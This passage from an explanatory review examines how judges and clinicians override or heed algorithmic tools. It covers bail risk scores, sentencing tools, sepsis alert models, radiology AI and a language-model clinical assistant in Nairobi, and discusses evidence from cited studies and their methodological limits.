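An agency could avoid much of this conflict if it could reliably send exceptions to people and leave the rest to software. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that a classifier can identify the cases it cannot interpret correctly. To test this, an agency has to check a sample of the cases its software treated as routine, because the referred cases don't include the exceptions the software missed.

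The last dispute is over how well later review repairs mistakes. A binding tool does less damage if people can get a wrong decision changed quickly and recover what they lost. If review takes months, or if few of the people affected ask for it, the agency has to prevent more mistakes. The success rate of appeals cannot settle the dispute because it leaves out everyone who had good grounds to appeal but never did.

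## What happens when judges override risk scores

Bail hearings provide some of the best evidence on whether overrides correct more decisions than they spoil, because judges must by law answer a fairly narrow question about risk, and later records partly show whether they were right. But the two most careful studies seem to conflict. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, most judges did worse than their tool when they overrode it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the tool would have done worse than the judge, and showing it to the judge changed little.

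### The outcomes nobody sees

Court records contain evidence about lenient overrides, in which a judge releases someone the tool would have detained, but almost none about harsh overrides, in which a judge detains someone the tool would have released. This is because of the selective labels problem, which arises here because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

In a hypothetical group of 100 arrestees, a judge releases 80 and a risk tool would also release 80, but only 70 people are in both groups. Nine of those 70 miss court or commit a crime, as do three of the ten whom only the judge released, so the judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The tool's rate depends on how the ten people it would have released but the judge detained would have behaved. It ranges from about 11% if none of them would have misbehaved to about 24% if all ten would have,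 so the judge may have done worse than the tool or much better.

The comparison is almost useless if those ten outcomes are left open. When Angelova and colleagues applied the two extreme assumptions to real cases, they found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the tool.

A fair comparison also has to hold the release rate fixed. A judge who releases only the 50 people with the lowest scores will probably see less misconduct than a tool that releases 80, even if she agrees with the tool about who is riskier than whom. She has overridden it 30 times because she is more cautious, and her low misconduct rate says nothing about her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool set to release the same share of people, starting from the lowest score:

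effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates count only released defendants. A positive result means that the judge released riskier people by overriding the tool than she would have by following it. A result of zero means she and the tool are equally good at ranking defendants, no matter how many of its recommendations she rejects.

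### Sixty-two judges in one city

The study covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants. The tool gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. By law, judges could consider a fact about a defendant only if it was relevant to the risk of misconduct, meaning missing court or a new arrest.

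Judges worked in shifts, so the time of an arrest largely determined who heard the case, and judges on similar shifts received similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this near-random assignment to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. For all defendants at or below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone, which gave an estimated misconduct rate for the whole group. Several judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the trend did not have to extend far. They repeated this at each score to estimate how much misconduct to expect at any release rate if the tool's scores decided who was released.

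Judges overrode the tool in 12% of the cases in which it recommended release and 54% of those in which it recommended detention, or 18% overall. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had made the decisions at the same release rates, or about 300 extra offences a year. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The override rates and the 2.4-point difference come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* also gives the 90% and 10% figures.

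Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, with a margin of error from none to about 13. The estimates are also too imprecise to identify reliably which judges belong to that group. But luck cannot explain all of the variation, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random. This claim is less certain. It relies on comparing the actual misconduct rate among released defendants, 15.9%, with an estimated rate of 14.7% if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, judges detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. But the estimate could be off by about two points in either direction, so the detained people may have been the riskier group. Releasing everyone would also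 increase incidents from roughly 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit them.

The main finding is more robust. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, which suggests that the judges who appeared to do badly were not just focusing on violent crime and tolerating missed hearings. At least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group the researchers examined, whether they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge. These checks cannot rule out every other motive, such as mercy towards a defendant who was caring for a sick parent.

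The study's definition of an override is another weakness. Angelova and colleagues classified defendants by whether they went free, so a judge who set bail at $500 and expected the defendant to pay it counts as having detained him if he couldn't. Some of the harsh overrides may therefore come from judges who agreed with the tool about the risk but misjudged what the defendant could pay.

### What the better judges did differently

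The judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as other judges did, and for people with similar risk scores and records. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge beat the tool. Former police officers were less likely to do so.

To find out what separated the better judges from the weaker ones, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from facts the tool also used. The two models performed almost identically, so both groups treated criminal records and current charges similarly. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The researchers concluded that the groups differed in how they used information the tool didn't have.

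Some of this information was in the report each judge read before the hearing. The report described the charge and gave the defendant's address and telephone number, neither of which affected the score. A court officer could add aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors or a charge of violence against an adult, although both did predict misconduct.

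The weaker judges were also more influenced by other defendants' cases. After they handled a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, though such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The better judges' rate barely changed.

In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much various facts mattered when they decided whether to require money bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race. The sample is small and the judges were describing their own behaviour, but their answers are consistent with the court records, in which the weaker judges relied more on money bail and the better ones more often ordered supervision or drug treatment.

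Part of the advantage of the top 10% of judges may come from these orders rather than from better predictions. If supervision persuades some people to come to court, a judge who orders it more often will see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she chooses them no better than other judges do. The tool could recommend check-ins by phone or in person, but it had no way of identifying people who needed treatment.

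Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the private information that the better judges use, or adding that information to the tool. Neither is certain to work. A tool could include a field for drug use, but officers would need a reliable way to find out about it, and a judge who learns that drug use matters might give it too much weight. The study gives little support for removing the tool, because even the better judges worked with it.

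### The Wisconsin trial

In Imai and colleagues' study in Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA printout only if the number was even. Imai and colleagues therefore did not have to rely on differences between judges. The judge could release an arrestee on a signature bond, a signed promise to return, or require a cash deposit. The table gives the results for the 1,891 cases, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

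| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required only a signature | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Arrestee missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The agreement figures come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of slightly updated data. It found that the judge followed 75.5% of the recommendations when shown them, whereas Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70%. In the half of the trial where the judge did not see the recommendations, the judge's decisions still matched about 70% of them. Seeing the printout therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

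This small effect disappears in the totals because it worked in both directions. The judge required only a signature in 705 cases in each half of the trial. When the tool recommended cash bail, the share of arrestees who had to pay rose from 43% without the printout to 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature, the share who had to pay fell from 15% to 11%.

The random assignment also lets Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the selective labels problem. Because cases received a printout at random, the halves with and without one should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well if released on a signature. If the printout leads the judge to release one more of these people per 100 cases, it must also have reduced needless cash bail by one case per 100. The researchers can count the first change and infer the second from it, although they cannot identify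 the people affected.

The judge's error rate did not change significantly in the trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered, meaning large enough to detect an effect, but this is true only of large effects. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that, for new criminal activity, the judge made about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the printout, with a margin of error of about seven either way. The trial would probably have missed a reduction of two or three mistakes per 100 cases, which a busy court might well consider worthwhile.

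Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, with little effect on racial differences. Both analyses use data from the first year of a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months, so the full results could differ.

The tool never decided alone whether an arrestee was released, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how many errors it would have made. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have made more errors than the judge, whether the outcome measured was missed hearings or violent crime. It typically erred by recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. The researchers also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge.

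### How both results can hold

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who could see a tool with the tool alone, which indicates how much a court might gain from following the tool. The main comparison in Wisconsin was between a judge who could see a tool and one who could not, which indicates how much a court gains from giving judges the tool's output. A tool can be better than most judges and still have little effect on them if they mostly decide as they would have without it.

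The studies appear to conflict over how well a tool would do by itself, but much of the conflict comes from how they set the release rate. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as issued, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25% when deciding without the printout.

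This matters a great deal when the outcome is rare. In a hypothetical group of 100 arrestees, six would commit a violent crime if released on a signature. A judge requires cash from 25 people, including three of the six. She makes 25 mistakes, because 22 people pay needlessly and she misses three. A tool that requires cash from 36 people, including four of the six, makes 34 mistakes: 32 needless payments and two misses. If the tool keeps the same ranking of arrestees but requires cash from only 25, still including those four, it makes 23 mistakes, two fewer than the judge.

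This count also gives a needless cash bail and a missed violent crime equal weight. Someone who thinks a violent crime does 20 times as much harm as a needless cash bail would prefer the tool even at its harsher setting. Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough. Dane County could make the tool more lenient by changing its local table of recommendations, without altering the scores.

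The settings also differed. Judges in the city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor present. The judge in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides. More private information should make good overrides easier, and a tool tested on a city's own defendants should leave fewer errors for judges to correct than one built from national data. It isn't possible to tell from either study how much of the gap each difference explains.

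### Recommendations, blame and elections

A printout such as the PSA's combines a score with a recommendation, and judges may respond differently to each. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated their effects using records from Kentucky. Judges there already received a rating of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant. In June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for people at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated the rating.

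After the change, decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation. But the same policy required judges to consider the rating, which some may not have done before, and this could explain part of the rise. Albright estimated from earlier decisions that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone had increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk boundary.

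A second check supports this. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had no earlier convictions, missed hearings or pending cases, so judges learned nothing new from a "low" rating. The share of lenient decisions for these defendants still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed official advice can share the blame with whoever designed the advice, instead of taking it all herself. The records are consistent with this but do not show what judges were thinking. Some may have regarded the new recommendation as the legislature's view of what was right.

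Releases fell after US officials stopped the immigration tool from recommending release. Albright points out that the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the fall does not isolate the effect of the recommendation. She cites better evidence from research on sentencing guidelines, which looked at cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences that judges gave.

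Elections change the consequences of a mistake for judges, even when the defendants are no different. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have done little to improve safety.

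This makes it risky to treat a fall in overrides as an improvement. A court administrator who saw judges following the tool more closely in October might conclude that training had worked, when the judges were worried about the November election. In Kentucky, the same wish to avoid blame could have helped defendants, because the recommendation was lenient.

### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

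Overrides are harder to assess at sentencing than at bail, because a study that counts only reoffending leaves out the judge's other aims, such as punishment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

The review summarises Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's work on Virginia, which introduced a tool in 2003 to identify lower-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Judges often departed from the tool's advice, and tended to be more lenient towards young people. Marital status and employment were also associated with leniency. Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest.

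The leniency towards young people may be a legitimate use of discretion. Youth usually raises a risk score because younger people reoffend more, but it is also a traditional reason for mercy. There is no similar justification for treating people differently by race. The racial pattern might partly reflect facts missing from the data, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it may be bias against an outside group. Making the tool binding would prevent the racial pattern in overrides, but it would also prevent leniency towards young people.

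Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to divert people. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this result as tentative because the simulation assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which leaves the selective labels problem unsolved.

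The tool's influence on Virginia's judges faded over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find this reassuring, because people who worry about automation bias expect staff to depend more on a tool as they get used to it. But the decline is reassuring only if judges had learned which recommendations to distrust, and they may just have stopped reading them.

Judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a recently introduced sentencing tool, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), for which Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in the state's criminal courts. Some judges called the tool useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributed the judges' disregard for the tool to the way the courts were organised rather than to personal distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges receive before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered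 the tool after years of opposition, and information about it did not reach judges properly. Albright cites the study as an example of the gap between how officials are expected to use algorithms and how they do use them.

Court records don't show whether a judge considered a risk score and rejected it or never looked at it. A state could easily mistake decisions made without looking at the score for overrides, and conclude that it needs a more accurate tool or more obedient judges. In Pennsylvania, a better first step would have been to check what information judges were getting.

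### What a decisive study would have to measure

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise this research around how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges use it. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the others. They cite a review of six American pretrial tools whose ability to rank people ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, a tool gives a person who went on to reoffend a higher score than one who did not about 70% of the time. That is useful, but it leaves plenty of room for a judge who knows something relevant to improve on the tool's prediction.

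They conclude that tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The Wisconsin trial supports this, as does a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, although more than half of them had a serious risk of bias. The Kentucky estimate is hard to call modest, but it concerns a recommendation backed by state policy, and it measures how much judges' decisions changed, not whether they improved.

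Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no evidence that judges rely too much on tools. Frequent overrides rule out blind obedience but not automation bias, because a judge who rejects a third of all recommendations may still accept those that contradict the police report in front of her. To detect that, researchers would need to know what each judge had read.

A better study would ask judges for a provisional decision before they see the tool. This would separate real changes of mind from the 70% of recommendations that a judge would have matched anyway. The study could do this in a random half of cases, since the request itself may change how judges decide. It could also randomly assign whether judges see a score, a score with a recommendation, or a recommendation that stands unless they give reasons. The last version would come close to testing a binding tool in places where the law requires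 a judge to decide.

Judges would also need to record their reasons for departing from the tool. Where the reason was mercy, researchers would have to ask how detention would have affected the defendant's work and ability to care for children. Researchers should also record who stayed in jail and whether the judge's order or unpaid bail kept them there.

The study would still face the selective labels problem for defendants whom every judge would detain. Courts could reduce the problem by releasing some borderline defendants at random, if the law allowed, or by randomly assigning cases to judges who differ widely in leniency.

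Such a trial would also have to be much larger than the Wisconsin one. If 15.9% of released defendants miss court or face a new arrest, as in the mid-Atlantic city, a trial with two equal groups needs about 6,800 released defendants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 2.4 percentage points. At that city's release rate, that takes about 8,200 hearings, more than four times the number analysed in Dane County. Finding out which judges should have discretion would take even more. The city's 62 judges heard about 600 cases each, and researchers still could not reliably tell the good ones from the rest.

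## What happens when clinicians review a tool's output

Hospitals can often check a forecast sooner than courts can, because a blood test or a later scan may show whether the patient was ill. But treatment complicates the check. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient recovers, the drug may have worked or the alert may have been false. The conditions of review also differ, because a judge gets one printout per defendant, while a nurse may get alerts throughout a shift and has to decide which ones to check in person.

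### How a threshold sets the number of false alarms

Two rates describe how well an alert threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without it who don't.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 5% of them, or 50, have a dangerous condition. A tool with 80% sensitivity flags 40 of the 50 and misses ten. If its specificity is 85%, it also flags 15% of the 950 other patients, or about 143 people. Staff get about 183 alerts, of which 22% are correct. The tool classifies most patients correctly, but false alerts outnumber true ones because there are 19 patients without the condition for every one who has it.

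The hospital can move the threshold. The table shows the same 1,000 patients at three invented settings, with the example above in the middle.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients found | Patients missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 70% | 45 | 5 | 285 | 14% |
| Middle | 80% | 85% | 40 | 10 | 143 | 22% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 30 | 20 | 48 | 39% |

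The low setting finds five more patients than the middle one but adds about 142 false alerts, or 28 for each extra patient. That may be worthwhile if a missed patient could die and a false alert takes a nurse two minutes.

But this assumes that staff respond to every alert. Staff who see many alerts that need no action tend to pay less attention to later ones, which is called alert fatigue. If staff at the low setting act on only 60% of alerts, true and false alike, they reach 27 of the 50 patients. If staff at the less sensitive high setting act on 95%, they reach 28 or 29, with a sixth of the false alarms.

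The share of alerts that staff dismiss does not show whether they are tired or judging the alerts well. In the middle row, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 78% of alerts. Similarly, if a hospital's doctors override 90% of pop-up warnings about drug interactions, the doctors may be careless or the warning threshold may be badly set. The hospital can find out which only by checking some of the prescriptions for which doctors overrode a warning.

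### Epic's sepsis model

Thresholds are especially hard to set for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because few patients have it but delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so hospitals have good reason to tolerate many false alarms.

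Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it independently in 2021. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, it detected 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 for how well the model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

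One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order adds little to what she knows. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment article, reports that the model's success rate was 87% overall, but 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures probably measure how well the model ranked patients, since its alerts caught far fewer cases.

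The same article reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to fatigue and workload as well as to the model. If about 12% of the alerts at that health system were also correct, staff could have acknowledged nearly all of the correct ones or missed most of them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It can be trained on data from each hospital's own past patients, and its developers revised the inputs that had caused trouble. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version's ranking score was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. It also did better when the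 researchers used only data from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases. The next table shows approximate numbers per 1,000 encounters, calculated from their published rates. Each encounter is counted once, even if it set off several alerts.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
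|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

Michigan had to set the model's threshold at a score of 14 to find 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory could find the same share with a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. The model also did better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began before patients arrived. Sepsis that develops on a ward is harder to distinguish from the patient's other problems.

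Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Some patients get no usable score in time. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the sepsis began within an hour of the patient's arrival, before a blood count was available.

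The study also has a version of the selective labels problem. A case counted as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose infection everyone missed would count as not having sepsis. An alert might also have prompted the orders that later made it look correct. Sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

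### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University's health system built its own tool, Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Sendak, a physician at Duke's innovation institute, describes how in 2016 the health system's leaders assembled a team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians to bring the tool into routine care.

Even so, the tool did not fit easily into the emergency department. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how it disrupted working relationships, which staff had to repair before it could be effective. Much of this work fell to rapid response nurses, who passed the tool's warnings to doctors. Neither the nurses nor the doctors could inspect the calculation used to identify patients who might need attention. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes one of the nurses, Dina Sarro,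 on doctors asking her why a patient had been identified: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

The nurses worked out new ways to present the warnings. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* mentions that they drew on what they knew about the team's schedules. A nurse who knows when a doctor is free can pick a time when the doctor is likely to listen, which the software could not do. Like the clerks Suchman observed, the nurses did work that the system's records would not show.

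A nurse who checks alerts first can also reduce the number of false ones that reach a doctor. In the earlier example, suppose she spends five minutes on each of the 183 alerts, then passes on 38 of the 40 true ones and 30 of the 143 false ones. Doctors get 68 alerts instead of 183, and more than half are right. But the nurse has spent about 15 hours on the review and left out two patients whose alerts were true. A hospital that measures only doctors' time would count neither her hours nor those two patients.

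Elish and Watkins explain how staff made Sepsis Watch usable, but their study is not evidence that it reduced deaths.

### Prompt responses to TREWS

The best-known evidence on survival comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that one community hospital that adopted TREWS had previously used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped design TREWS around the way they worked.

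A 2022 study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues covered more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies the work as a prospective cohort study, although some later articles call it a trial. The researchers followed patients forward in time and did not randomize which patients' alerts got a prompt response.

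Prompt responses may therefore have gone to patients who were more likely to survive anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis set off an alert. Half have obvious symptoms and a 10% chance of dying, and the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% chance. Doctors respond promptly to 350 of the obvious cases and 200 of the confusing ones, and the speed of the response has no effect on survival. Among the 550 patients with a prompt response, 75 die, or 13.6%. Among the other 450, 75 also die, or 16.7%. Prompt responses appear to reduce mortality by about three percentage points, but the whole difference comes from which patients received them.

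The bias could also go in the other direction. If doctors rushed to the sickest patients, prompt responses would look less useful than they were. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age and blood pressure, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked unwell. A busy night could also delay responses and worsen the rest of a patient's care.

Other evidence makes a real benefit plausible. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems* describes a randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. Because assignment was random, the alerts probably caused this difference, although faster antibiotics do not guarantee survival. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18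 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. This too is an association, and hospitals that introduce alerts often improve training and treatment at the same time.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that clinicians' role in the design was a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's first model. That is reasonable, but the two systems also differed in their data, what they predicted and how much support hospitals gave them, so nobody can credit the design process alone.

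### Radiologists who disagree with a tool

A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but a radiologist who doubts a tool's reading of a scan mostly has only the same scan to check. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed how radiologists handled such doubts in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used different tools, for lung cancer, breast cancer and estimating children's bone age.

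In all three, the tool's output often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation. Radiologists wanted to be more certain before they signed a diagnosis, and an unexplained difference made them less certain. A colleague who disagreed could have pointed to a shadow on the image and discussed it with them.

Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the tool's results to reconsider their own conclusions. They developed ways of questioning a result, relating it to what they had seen until they could explain the difference. This took considerable effort, and they were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists routinely ignored the result or accepted it without much thought.

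In both of these habits, the tool's result did not contribute to anyone's reasoning, although hospital records might make them look like opposites, with one doctor rejecting the tool and another trusting it. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists worked, so their account does not establish that the lung cancer department made more accurate diagnoses.

An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested radiologists' accuracy by giving them AI predictions about chest X-rays. The 2023 version found that the predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that the 2025 version involved 227 radiologists and found that they gave the tool's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

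A clinician who gives a tool's result too little weight can reach the wrong diagnosis. For example, a radiologist might think there is a 20% chance that an X-ray shows pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The tool then gives a result that is six times as likely with pneumonia as without it. If the tool has used evidence that she has not, she should multiply her odds by six, which gives 6 to 4, or 60%. If she raises her estimate only to 35%, and treats patients only above 50%, she won't treat this patient, who probably has pneumonia.

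If the tool reacted to a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, she would be right to change her assessment less, because otherwise she would count the shadow twice. Without an explanation, she can't easily tell whether the tool reacted to that shadow or to something else. This may be why the lung cancer radiologists' questioning was useful, and why simply telling radiologists to trust a tool more could create new errors.

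The experiment took place outside normal care, so wrong answers harmed nobody. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* examined radiologists who used a tool for pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) with real patients. Their agreement with the tool was uneven, changed over time and differed persistently between radiologists. An average could therefore hide the fact that some of them used the tool well.

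### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns, see most of its patients. In February 2024, Penda added AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, to its electronic records. Clinicians pressed a button to get comments on a case.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the tool's first version. The tool's advice almost always followed local guidelines, but 115 responses, or 7.8%, contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians wholly or partly adopted 67 of these, or 58%. In 118 visits, clinicians changed their notes in ways that reduced a risk to the patient. In another 362, they kept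 a risky plan despite helpful advice from the tool.

The earlier formula for overrides can be applied roughly to these counts. Clinicians rejected 42% of the harmful recommendations and about 75% of the helpful ones, the reverse of what the formula requires. If the harmful and helpful advice mattered equally, then on these figures following every recommendation would have been safer than what the clinicians did.

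However, the clinicians made no changes in 62% of all visits, so reluctance to revise a finished note, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain much of the pattern. A later audit of the 37 most serious recommendations found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, for example when the tool endorsed an incorrect treatment the clinician had already chosen. Leaving the note unchanged would then count as following harmful advice, whereas after a useful correction it would count as ignoring the tool.

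Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checks the record whenever a clinician finishes a section. A green mark means the tool found no concern, and a yellow bell means it has advice, which the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can keep the original decision.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the new version in almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to it. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in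 about 49% and 57%.

At first, clinicians with the tool left a serious ("red") warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The share was about the same among clinicians who could not see the warnings, whose visits the software checked in the background. Managers then coached staff, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how they compared with others. Penda also fixed delays in the warnings. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others. The share of visits whose first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians may have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

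A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the tool and so could not see the several red warnings it had produced. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen also died, after the tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant's death happened early in the rollout, when warnings did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

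The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, and in 21% of visits that ended with a green mark. A clinician under pressure to clear every red warning would therefore sometimes change a diagnosis that the physicians would have accepted.

The physicians judged care only from the notes, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. After eight days, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that chance could explain.

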